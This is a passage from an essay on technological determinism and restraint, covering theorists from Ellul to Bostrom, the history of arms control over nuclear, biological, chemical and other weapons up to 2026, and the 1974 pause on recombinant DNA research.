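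*Technological Determinism*, a set of university course notes, summarizes Ellul as saying that technology need not be unstoppable but is becoming so because people have given up responsibility for it. On this reading, which is more careful than the frequent one that technology simply is unstoppable, he was describing how people behave, and they could behave differently. His argument also depends on everyone agreeing about what counts as efficient. A method may be best for speed but poor for safety or cost, and somebody has to decide which matters more.

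The American economist Robert Heilbroner returned to Marx's mills in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He argued that technologies follow a fairly fixed order, so societies had to pass through the hand-mill to reach the steam-mill. His reasons were that different people often make the same invention at about the same time, that inventions rarely go far beyond existing knowledge, and that experts can often predict the next steps. All three support a fixed order, but they don't show that societies have to keep advancing through it.

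Heilbroner seems to have seen this. He accepted that a society's rewards and attitudes affect the speed and direction of its technological advance. He ended by limiting determinism to a period of history when market economies had unleashed technical change but the institutions for guiding it were still rudimentary. If he was right, determinism could become less true as those institutions improve, so it is odd that people cite his article to show that building them is pointless.

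Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, asked in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) how technology could be out of control when people plainly control each part of it. His answer, as *Technological Determinism* outlines it, is that we may control individual developments but not the overall result, which consists largely of unintended side effects. He called this technological drift. For example, each family in a town may have a good reason to buy a car. Shops then move to the edge of town because customers can drive there, the bus company loses passengers and closes, and soon a family without a car can't buy food. Nobody voted for this result, and children who grow up there will think of it as how the world is.

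Drift is unlike the tide Cnut faced, because the families could have kept their bus if they had seen what was coming and acted together. Winner even proposed a form of Luddism in which people would deliberately take systems apart, or do without them for a time, to find out how much they had come to depend on them.

Believing in determinism has political effects whether or not it is true, because voters who think a technology is coming anyway see nothing to decide. Dotson (2015) says this antidemocratic slant is well recognised among scholars, and asks how citizens come to see certain technologies as unavoidable. He extends the question to "permissionless innovation", the doctrine popular in Silicon Valley that inventors shouldn't need approval before they try something.

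### The bicycle and the keyboard

By the 1980s many scholars of technology had turned against determinism. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out the main alternative, the social construction of technology, in a 1984 article that used the bicycle as its example. The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, the penny-farthing, had pedals fixed to its front wheel, so a bigger wheel meant more speed. Athletic young men liked it, partly because it was dangerous. Women in long skirts and older riders thought the danger made it a bad machine, so the two groups disagreed about whether the same bicycle worked.

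The air-filled tyre had a similar history. John Dunlop and others promoted it as a cure for vibration. That didn't interest racing cyclists, who thought the tyre looked ridiculous. When riders with air tyres began to win races, the cyclists came to see the tyre as a way to go faster. By the late 1890s almost everyone had settled on the low, chain-driven bicycle that we still ride. Pinch and Bijker call this settling "closure", and they argue that efficiency can't explain it, because the groups first had to agree on what a bicycle was for.

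This is a good reply to Ellul but a weaker one to the Cnut argument. Every group in the bicycle story wanted some machine to ride. Pinch and Bijker explain why we have this bicycle, but a determinist could accept every detail and still say that some bicycle was bound to come. Winner published another objection in 1993, that historians who study the groups that argued over a design will tend to miss the people who never got a say in it.

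Economists reached a related conclusion through path dependence, the idea that early and sometimes accidental events can fix a later outcome. In 1985 Paul David used the QWERTY keyboard as an example. Typists learned the layout that offices already had, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. In 1990 Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed David's claim that a better keyboard had lost out. The evidence for that claim does look weak, but the general mechanism doesn't depend on it.

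W. Brian Arthur and his colleagues modelled the mechanism with balls in an urn. The simplest version starts with one red ball and one blue. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The first draw raises that colour's share from a half to two thirds. Once there are a thousand balls, a single draw changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share eventually settles at a level that could be almost anything and depends largely on the first few draws.

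If technologies develop like this, a small early push can change which version of a technology people end up with, while a large push later may achieve little. People would then have more influence over a technology's direction than determinists allow, but this doesn't show that they can do without the technology altogether.

### Momentum, and the best time to act

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, thought that both camps were describing the same systems at different ages. Society shapes a system when it is new, but the system does more to shape society as it matures. In *Networks of Power* (1983) he compared the electric networks of Berlin, Chicago and London, which politics did much to shape when they were new. London's many local authorities guarded their independence, and the city had a jumble of small power stations long after Berlin and Chicago had built large, unified systems.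 But as a network grows, it acquires expensive equipment, laws written to suit it, and trained engineers, customers and investors who have a reason to keep it going in the same direction. Hughes called this technological momentum.

Unlike autonomy, momentum describes how much effort it would take to change a technology's course, and people sometimes make that effort. The concept suggests acting early, but David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Birmingham, explained why that is so difficult.

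Collingridge's dilemma, from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that a technology is easiest to change while it is new, when nobody can say what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the motor car. Early in the twentieth century, a British Royal Commission decided that the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. The commissioners could hardly have foreseen the suburbs, traffic jams and smog that cars would bring.

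The dilemma affects what a moratorium, a halt for a limited time or until some condition is met, can achieve. An early moratorium causes little disruption, but its supporters have no casualties to point to. Waiting for that evidence makes a moratorium easier to justify, but by then the industry has a lot to lose. Stopping early resolves the dilemma only if people learn in the meantime from laboratory tests, small trials or experience abroad. The British law that kept light cars off the roads until 1896 provided such a delay, but Parliament learned little from it.

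Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much. He advised decision-makers to prefer technologies whose mistakes show up quickly and are cheap to correct, and to keep alternatives available so that they can change their minds. The advice is sensible, but the dilemma is much worse for some technologies than for others. Even before a bomb is widely used, people know that it kills. The harm that is hard to foresee comes mostly from things people buy for harmless reasons, like the car.

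### Dafoe's mechanism: selection by competition

Hughes had brought time into the debate, and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, added a mechanism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He complained that scholars mostly used "determinism" as an insult, to dismiss claims that deserved an answer. He preferred to treat it as a matter of degree, applying the term to any theory that puts relatively more weight on technology's own tendencies and on how it shapes society. Under this definition, determinists and their opponents can both be right under different conditions.

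The most important condition is scale. A historian who spends years on one workshop or one decade of cycling will find people arguing, changing their minds and choosing, while somebody who compares continents over a thousand years will see the same kinds of weapons, states and machines spreading almost everywhere. Both descriptions can be accurate, just as a crowd may leave a stadium at a very predictable rate even though each person chooses when to stand up.

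But scale alone doesn't explain why the large pattern should run in one direction. Dafoe's explanation, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, is that competition does the choosing:

1. States, firms and other groups try out different technologies, and different ways of organising themselves to use them.
2. Some of these combinations bring more wealth or more military power than others.
3. Groups that have them conquer their rivals, drive them out of business, or frighten them into copying.
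4. After enough time, the combinations that bring power are common and the others are rare, whatever most people would have preferred.

This result can happen without anyone wanting it. Every group is free to choose, but groups that choose weakness tend to disappear or reverse their choice. This explanation also replaces the vague idea that technology has a will of its own with something historians can look for.

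Dafoe presents the mechanism as a special case of sociotechnical selectionism, a broader theory in which technologies vary and some pressure selects among them. If the pressure comes from fashion, religion or law, the result may look much as Pinch and Bijker would expect. The result looks deterministic when military and economic competition overwhelms all other pressures.

For that to happen, the technology has to confer a real advantage, not just prestige. Rivals must be close enough to use the advantage, and the competition must be so harsh that the losers change or disappear. The competition also has to last long enough, with no agreement or authority to suspend it. If any of these conditions isn't met, the prediction of inevitability fails.

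The cases from before 1900 fit fairly well. No rival could exploit Tokugawa Japan's old-fashioned guns until foreign warships arrived, whereas English districts without threshing machines had to compete with districts that had them. Bicycles gave no country power over another, so riders and makers were free to argue about them.

If we decide that a technology must have been advantageous because it spread, our reasoning is circular and the theory can explain anything. To test it, we would have to estimate the advantage beforehand, from trials or costs, and then see whether the technology spread. Another difficulty is that conquest has rarely eliminated whole states since 1945, so the selection of states now works mainly through fear and imitation. Leaders copy what they believe will make their rivals stronger, but they can be wrong. Rivals who both expect to lose from a weapon may also prefer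 to agree not to build it.

Competition also has no fixed timescale. A slight advantage in a weakly competitive market may take a century to matter, while a decisive one in wartime may take a year. Dafoe's theory is most useful for replacing "can anyone stop this?" with answerable questions about how large the advantage is, who could exploit it, and how soon.

### The completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put inevitability in its most general form in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), where he proposed the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He restated it in 2014, in his book *Superintelligence* and elsewhere (EA Forum, *Technological completion conjecture*).

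The argument for it resembles Ogburn's. Even if nobody pays for research on some capability, science advances elsewhere, instruments improve, and general understanding grows. Eventually either somebody stumbles on an indirect route or the direct route becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough. So funders' choices now affect when people get a capability, but not whether they do. Bostrom points out that the distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. We may have no idea where a traveller will be an hour after she sets off, but be fairly sure that she will reach her destination within five hours.

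He says the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to achieve. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do it, even though science in general continues. Successful relinquishment, which means giving up a dangerous line of technology for good, would be an example. The conjecture therefore assumes that relinquishment will fail, at least for capabilities that matter, without proving that it must.

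The conjecture is also much weaker than the Cnut argument. It sets no deadline, and it is about capabilities rather than particular machines, so it would allow people to abandon airships for ever if they had another way to fly. Bostrom adds that having a capability doesn't mean using it, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws in force at the time. So someone who accepts the conjecture could still work to ensure that a vaccine arrives before the disease it prevents.

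In a shorter essay with the same title, Bostrom explains why relinquishment tends to fail with a reason close to Dafoe's. When a country stopped its own growth in the past, others kept growing and eventually became strong enough to invade it or force it to reform. He notes that a single authority governing the whole world would have no outside competitor to fear. It might be able to hold a technology back indefinitely, though he thinks such an authority might increase some other risks.

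The remaining clause, about efforts not ceasing, refers to science and technology as a whole, so it can still hold when one kind of research is banned. Progress elsewhere keeps making the banned work easier. In the earlier example, a ban cut 20 teams to two. If each team's odds double every ten years, after 33 years two teams have the same yearly chance of success as all 20 had at the start. A permanent ban would therefore have to get stricter as the work got easier, until it could catch even a very small group, while a ten-year ban could stay much the same.

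## Nuclear, biological and other weapons since 1945

Weapons should provide the strongest case for the Cnut argument. Dafoe's account of inevitability depends on rivals gaining by adopting what others refuse, and few gain more from this than an army whose enemy has disarmed. If governments have held back weapons anyway, restraint can work even when competition discourages it. But a weapon may also be missing because it was expensive, unreliable or worse than existing weapons, so for each one we have to ask whether anybody wanted it.

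### The race for the bomb

Physicists were the first to try to hold back the atomic bomb. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, got results that Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained as the splitting of the uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that a chain reaction might make a bomb, and asked colleagues in America, Britain and France to stop publishing. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway in April 1939, and within days two scientists in Hamburg had written to the German war office about nuclear explosives. American physicists kept later results secret, which may have delayed the Germans.

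The United States started its bomb project largely out of fear that Germany would build one first. This race argument turned out to be wrong about Germany. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the German effort stayed small. In late 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing this. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project when he learned that the Germans had given up. His colleagues stayed because by then the project had factories, a huge staff and a war against Japan to keep it going. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945.

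In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for controlling the bomb. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, beginning with the uranium mines. It would inspect all countries, and no great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. Once this system was running, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union proposed that everyone ban and destroy the bombs first and arrange controls afterwards.

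Each plan left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviets would have let in inspectors and stopped their own work while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs without knowing whether somebody was secretly building more. The talks failed, and they might have failed under any plan, since Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945. Helped by spies inside the American project, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, and as far as anyone can tell the diplomacy did not delay it.

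### How far the bomb spread

Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than President Kennedy feared. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) told reporters on 21 March that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. In 1975 there were six or seven. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had the bomb, India had tested a device in 1974 that it called peaceful, and Israel probably had weapons but has never admitted it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) now counts nine nuclear-armed states, including Pakistan and North Korea, which have joined since 1975.

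Kennedy said only that this might happen "unless we are successful" in getting a ban on nuclear tests. He was answering a reporter who doubted that a ban was still possible, so he had a reason to make the alternative sound bad. The ban he got that August was weaker than the one he wanted. It allowed underground tests, and France and China refused to sign it. A country also doesn't need a test to build a simple bomb. The Americans dropped an untested design on Hiroshima, and South Africa built six bombs without a full test. So the test ban can explain only a small part of the gap between 15 or 20 nuclear powers and seven.

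Many countries that considered the bomb also changed their minds. States have begun or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, depending on the count. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so roughly three in four of those programmes have not produced a lasting arsenal. That share somewhat overstates restraint, because it counts a few exploratory studies the same as a nearly finished bomb, and because Iran may still build one. But the list includes countries that almost certainly could have succeeded, such as Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up, although Moscow controlled the launch codes.

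#### Did the treaty do it?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. It lets the five states that tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 keep their weapons for the time being, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and get help with peaceful nuclear energy. The treaty has 191 parties, according to WTOP News' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

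The number of countries in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is limited evidence of its success, because those with no interest in a bomb had the least reason to refuse to join. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. Iraq and Libya ran secret nuclear weapons programmes while they were members. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006.

But the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) can matter to a country that would give up the bomb if its neighbours did too. Argentina and Brazil had long suspected each other, and both had nuclear facilities that could have led to a weapon. In 1991 they set up a joint agency whose inspectors check both countries, and both later joined the NPT. A promise alone would probably not have been enough, because each government needed a way to find out whether the other was keeping it.

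#### Alliances, export controls and cost

A country that trusts a nuclear-armed ally has less need for its own bomb. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build one but relied on American protection instead. That protection also gave the United States leverage. When South Korea and Taiwan started programmes, it threatened to reduce its support, and both backed down. Alliances don't fully explain which countries built bombs, however. Britain and France had American protection and still built them, while Sweden gave up its programme without belonging to an alliance.

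Export controls restrict supply. Making plutonium or highly enriched uranium is the hardest part of building a nuclear bomb, so the equipment for it is a chokepoint, as advanced chips are for AI. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporting countries responded by agreeing on stricter rules. In 1976, under American pressure, South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium.

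Pakistan got round the controls on nuclear technology. The engineer A. Q. Khan came home from a job in the Netherlands in 1975 with designs for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Pakistan bought parts from European firms, often one component at a time, and Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The controls probably delayed these countries by years, but they did not stop Pakistan or North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

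What a government would have to give up for the bomb explains its decision better than cost alone. Swedish officers who had wanted nuclear weapons lost enthusiasm as they came to see that paying for them would mean fewer aircraft and other conventional forces. Cost by itself explains little, because North Korea built the bomb despite being very poor.

Some governments have also used force. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a bigger, secret programme that inspectors dismantled only after the 1991 Gulf War. The bombing may have made Iraq more determined to get a weapon, even as it made one harder to build.

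These causes are hard to separate because they strengthen one another. Inspections make it harder to hide a programme, export controls slow it down, and the delay gives allies more time to object. Alliances also reduce the number of governments willing to face these obstacles. Together, these causes delayed the bomb in several countries and have so far confined it to nine. Nobody can say how many countries would have it without the treaty. But many capable states wanted it at some point and most of them don't have it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that restraint changes nothing.

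### Nuclear arms control in late 2026

Limiting the arsenals of countries that have the bomb is a different task from stopping new countries from getting it, and it is going badly. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, which left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years. Inspections had already stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

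Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the Americans did the same. Donald Trump did not accept, because he wants a treaty that includes China. China has refused, although its arsenal has grown since 2020 from about 200 warheads to more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The refusal is understandable, because equal limits would either let China expand a great deal or force the Americans to give up most of their warheads. SIPRI estimates that China has 620 warheads and the United States 5,042.

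The nine states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, compared with some 70,000 in the mid-1980s. The total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they already retired. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the number available for use rose by roughly 130 in a year, to 9,745. SIPRI expects that states will soon add new warheads faster than they dismantle old ones.

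Members of the NPT met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026 to review the treaty, and failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran. Even a compromise would have contained very little, because by the last day negotiators had removed from the draft both the concern about North Korea's weapons and the direct call for a successor to New START (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026).

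Iran is the most likely tenth nuclear power. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again from 28 February 2026. In November, Iran still hadn't let inspectors into the bombed sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The IAEA has been unable to check on 972 pounds of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade and could be enough for up to ten bombs. It also doesn't know exactly where one of Iran's enrichment plants is. Members of Iran's parliament submitted a bill in September to leave the NPT, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026).

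SIPRI thinks the 2025 attacks on Iran undermined their own purpose by ending continuous monitoring. It seems right about the monitoring, but the attacks also destroyed much of the equipment Iran would need for a bomb. Whether they delayed a bomb or made one more likely will depend on what Iran does with the uranium.

On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who runs an American disarmament group, points out that the three countries have been in such a dialogue with Britain and France since 2010. No negotiations on a new treaty have begun. An analyst quoted in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (Cole, 2026) thinks China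 did well because it avoided committing to three-way negotiations.

For now, the limits on existing arsenals have lapsed, but the limit on the number of nuclear powers has held. That may depend on limiting arsenals too, because the countries without bombs agreed not to have them partly in exchange for disarmament, and some rely on an American guarantee that SIPRI considers less credible than it was.

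### Biological weapons and a treaty without inspectors

The United States had a large biological weapons programme from the Second World War until 25 November 1969, when President Richard Nixon renounced the weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. The country gave up less than it might seem. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, and the wind may carry them the wrong way. The Americans already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Germ weapons were also fairly cheap, so by developing them the United States was showing poorer countries how to threaten it.

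Most other governments agreed. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. It does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own programme, much of it hidden inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation founded around 1973. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, but Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the deaths. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when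 one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

This is one of the best examples in support of the Cnut argument. The United States gave up a weapon, almost every country promised to do the same, and the Soviet Union used the opportunity to build the largest germ-weapons programme in history. The American example may have had no influence, since some people in the Soviet programme seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. If a government can break a treaty for nearly twenty years without being caught, its rivals have good reason to distrust the next treaty.

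The same story only partly fits the race argument, however. It correctly implies that a rival would go ahead, but it also implies that the side that held back would suffer for it. The United States went without germ weapons for two decades while its main enemy stockpiled them, and nobody has identified anything it lost. This is partly because the Soviets could not deter anyone with a programme they denied having, and using it in a war would have risked a nuclear reply. We might judge the American decision less kindly if there had been such a war, or if the accident at Sverdlovsk had involved smallpox, which spreads from person to person.

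Restraint seems to have worked better outside the Soviet Union. The Biological Weapons Convention had 190 parties by the end of 2025. A few have cheated, and Iraq made anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1980s, when it had signed the convention but not ratified it. Most parties, though, appear never to have tried to make such weapons. Many probably didn't want them, and the ban may have helped to keep them unwanted, because no army could openly buy them or train with them, and no officer could openly build a career on them. The convention's only effect on the Soviet programme was to drive it into secrecy, but the weapons remained confined to a few states.

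Inspections would have made cheating harder, but perhaps not by much. A factory that makes vaccines uses much the same equipment as one that makes anthrax, and staff can clean it before inspectors arrive. Governments negotiated for years over an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch anyone. SIPRI reports that a working group on strengthening the convention drafted text in 2025 but then deadlocked over procedure.

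### Chemical weapons

The treaty against chemical weapons, unlike the one against biological weapons, has inspectors. Armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war but not its manufacture, and most of the great powers kept stocks. They did not use these weapons against one another on the battlefields of the Second World War, mainly because each expected the other to reply in kind. Italy did not expect retaliation when it gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s, nor did Japan when it used gas in China.

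The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans making and possessing chemical weapons as well as using them. Its 193 members have to declare their stocks, destroy them and let inspectors watch. The original deadline was 2007, but the United States did not finish until 2023. By then inspectors had verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, all that members had declared.

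Countries may hold chemical weapons they have not declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and handed over what it said was its whole arsenal. According to SIPRI, investigators later established that Syria had broken the treaty and used chemical weapons several times since 2014. That government has since fallen, and in 2025 the new one promised to help dismantle whatever was left. Inspectors also confirmed in 2025 that a riot control agent was present at battlefield sites in Ukraine. The convention allows police to use such agents but bans armies from using them as a method of warfare. There are also allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan.

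Modern armies mostly didn't want chemical weapons. Soldiers with masks and protective suits can survive a gas attack, the attackers have to wear the same clumsy gear, and ordinary explosives are more reliable. But gas remains useful to a government fighting rebels or civilians who have no masks, and both Saddam Hussein and the Syrian government used it this way. The ban has confined chemical weapons to a few users, and it has worked worst where the victims could neither protect themselves nor retaliate.

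### Blinding lasers and landmines

In 1995 governments added a ban on blinding lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on inhumane arms. Under the ban, armies may not use lasers designed to blind people permanently, and governments may not transfer them to anyone else. The ban doesn't cover research, and armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or damage sensors, even though these may blind someone by accident.

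Blinding lasers were close to deployment. A Chinese company was already offering a portable laser for sale in 1995, and the United States cancelled one of its own laser projects that October. As far as anyone knows, no army has since made blinding lasers a standard weapon, so the ban looks like a rare success at stopping a weapon that worked.

Armies gave up fairly little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers, though. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually aim a rifle at him too, and armies kept the lasers they cared about most, including ones that dazzle people temporarily. Generals may also have realised that their own pilots and gunners, who depend on their eyesight, would be especially vulnerable. There was some demand for blinding lasers, but the ban and the campaign behind it seem to have overcome that demand before soldiers or manufacturers came to depend on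 the weapon. Collingridge's dilemma hardly arose, because the harm was obvious in advance.

Countries can abandon a ban on a weapon when demand for it returns, as some did with anti-personnel mines. Most countries gave up these mines under a 1997 treaty, when Europe was mostly at peace and no longer seemed to need long defended borders. After Russia invaded Ukraine, five countries near Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) announced in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty, and all had left by February 2026. Lithuania had already become the first state to withdraw from the ban on cluster munitions. SIPRI sees a wider trend of governments putting military advantage ahead of arms control.

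Mines are cheap, any competent factory can make them, and they slow down an invading army. The countries that left the treaty banning them are the ones with the most reason to want them. This suggests that low demand for mines contributed more to the treaty's success than it appeared to when nobody expected an invasion. Most members have stayed, so the treaty may also have changed some governments' minds.

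### Weapons that nobody built

A list of famous weapons leaves out the ones nobody built, which makes restraint look rarer than it was. But counting every abandoned early design as an example of restraint would overstate how common it was.

Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. American planners took up the idea during the Second World War, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all explored it and then dropped it. American and Soviet diplomats proposed a treaty banning such weapons in 1979, but governments never concluded one, so a treaty can't explain why the three countries dropped the idea. The weapons had serious practical faults. The most intensely radioactive materials decay quickly, which makes them hard to store, and they endanger the people who handle them. Enemy soldiers might go on fighting for days before they fell ill. Once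 armies had hydrogen bombs, which destroy the target and also spread plenty of fallout, they had little reason to want radiological weapons.

In 1954 the physicist Edward Teller proposed a hydrogen bomb with a yield of ten gigatons, equivalent to ten billion tons of TNT or about 670,000 Hiroshima bombs. The largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested in 1961, had a yield of about 50 megatons, or one two-hundredth of Teller's.

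The mathematics of explosions helps explain why nobody built it. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so the area grows with the cube root squared:

area ∝ yield^(2/3)

A ten-gigaton bomb has 10,000 times the explosive power of a one-megaton bomb, but would devastate only about 10,000^(2/3), or 464, times the area. The same explosive power divided among 10,000 one-megaton bombs could devastate more than 21 times as much area as the single bomb. The difference would be even larger in practice, because much of the large bomb's blast would escape upwards out of the atmosphere. The large bomb would also be far too heavy for a missile. As missiles became more accurate, the nuclear powers moved to smaller warheads and retired the largest ones.

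Teller's bomb was never built, because the people who would have had to pay for it had better options, so nobody really prevented it. This is evidence against the crude determinist view that engineers build whatever is possible, but it shows very little about whether governments could refuse a weapon they wanted.

An abandoned design can also be revived when a government has a new reason to want it. In the early 1960s American engineers ground-tested a nuclear engine for Project Pluto, a cruise missile that could have stayed in the air for a very long time while spreading radioactive exhaust. The United States cancelled it in 1964, when ballistic missiles could do the job faster and without poisoning the countries along the route. Russia later took up the idea of a nuclear-powered cruise missile to fly round American missile defences, and it announced in October 2025 that one had made a long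 test flight. The weapon was delayed for sixty years because ballistic missiles were a good substitute, and the delay ended when Russia decided they were no longer good enough.

### Which weapons governments could hold back

The successes share some features, though no weapon has all of them. The judgements in this table are rough, especially those on military value.

| Weapon | Result so far | Production easy to detect? | Scarce materials? | Military value | Substitute |
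|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Confined to nine states, delayed in others | Usually | Yes | Very high | An ally's protection |
| Biological | Confined, with large-scale cheating | No | No | Doubtful | Nuclear weapons, for a few |
| Chemical | Confined, with some use | Partly | No | Low against protected troops | Explosives |
| Blinding lasers | Confined before wide deployment | Partly | No | Modest | Rifles, other lasers |
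| Anti-personnel mines | Confined, now spreading again | No | No | High on a threatened border | Partial |
| Radiological | Never used in war | Partly | Yes | Low | Hydrogen bombs |
| Ten-gigaton bomb | Never built | Yes | Yes | Very low | Smaller bombs |

Weak military value and good substitutes explain most of the easy cases. Both reduce demand for a weapon, so a ban makes little difference and is sometimes unnecessary. But such successes depend on circumstances. The Baltic states withdrew from the mine ban treaty in 2025 because Russia had become more dangerous, not because they had learned anything new about mines.

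Scarce materials and detectable production matter most when demand for a weapon is strong. According to SIPRI, the world has about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 565 tonnes of separated plutonium, but a handful of governments own most of it. Anyone else has to make their own in plants that are expensive, need specialised parts and are hard to hide for ever. This gives other governments time to offer protection, refuse exports, make threats or bomb the plant. Someone making anthrax, by contrast, can grow it from a small sample in ordinary equipment, so outsiders may never find out.

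The materials for a weapon can also become less scarce. SIPRI notes that every country with a civilian nuclear industry can produce material for a bomb. Centrifuges are also smaller and easier to hide than the plants that enriched uranium in the 1940s. But material is not always the main obstacle, because skill can be scarce too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, but it used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody fell ill.

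Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that governments can restrain something their rivals badly want, though governments had unusual advantages in restraining them. The Soviet germ programme shows how badly a promise can fail without those advantages, although the weapons turned out to be of little use. None of these cases is a lasting success in restraining a weapon that was at once powerful, cheap to make, easy to hide and hard to replace.

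## Research on genes and embryos since 1974

Biologists have several times asked one another to stop certain research, even though molecular biology ought to be very hard to restrain. It needs no uranium, a small team can do it in an ordinary building, and a discovery may bring a Nobel Prize or a fortune. The first of these requests, in 1974, is still the usual example of scientists voluntarily holding back.

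### The halt of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to a virus that infects bacteria. He then intended to put the combination into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned him to object. Berg consulted other colleagues, found he could not rule out a danger, and postponed the last step.

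Two years later the decision was no longer up to one laboratory, because Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found an easy way to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different sources, and to copy it in bacteria. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that when Boyer described their work at a conference in June 1973, somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA". Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during most of the controversy that followed. The scientists at the conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg.

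In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The halt would last until the hazards had been better evaluated or there was a way to stop the molecules from spreading. The letter also asked scientists to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to put off those experiments. Its eleven signatories admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

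Many people still wanted the technology. Drug companies needed about 24,000 animals to extract a pound of insulin, enough to treat 750 people for a year, according to Purohit's *The First Patented G.M.O*. Bacteria with the right gene might make it much more cheaply. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method during the halt.

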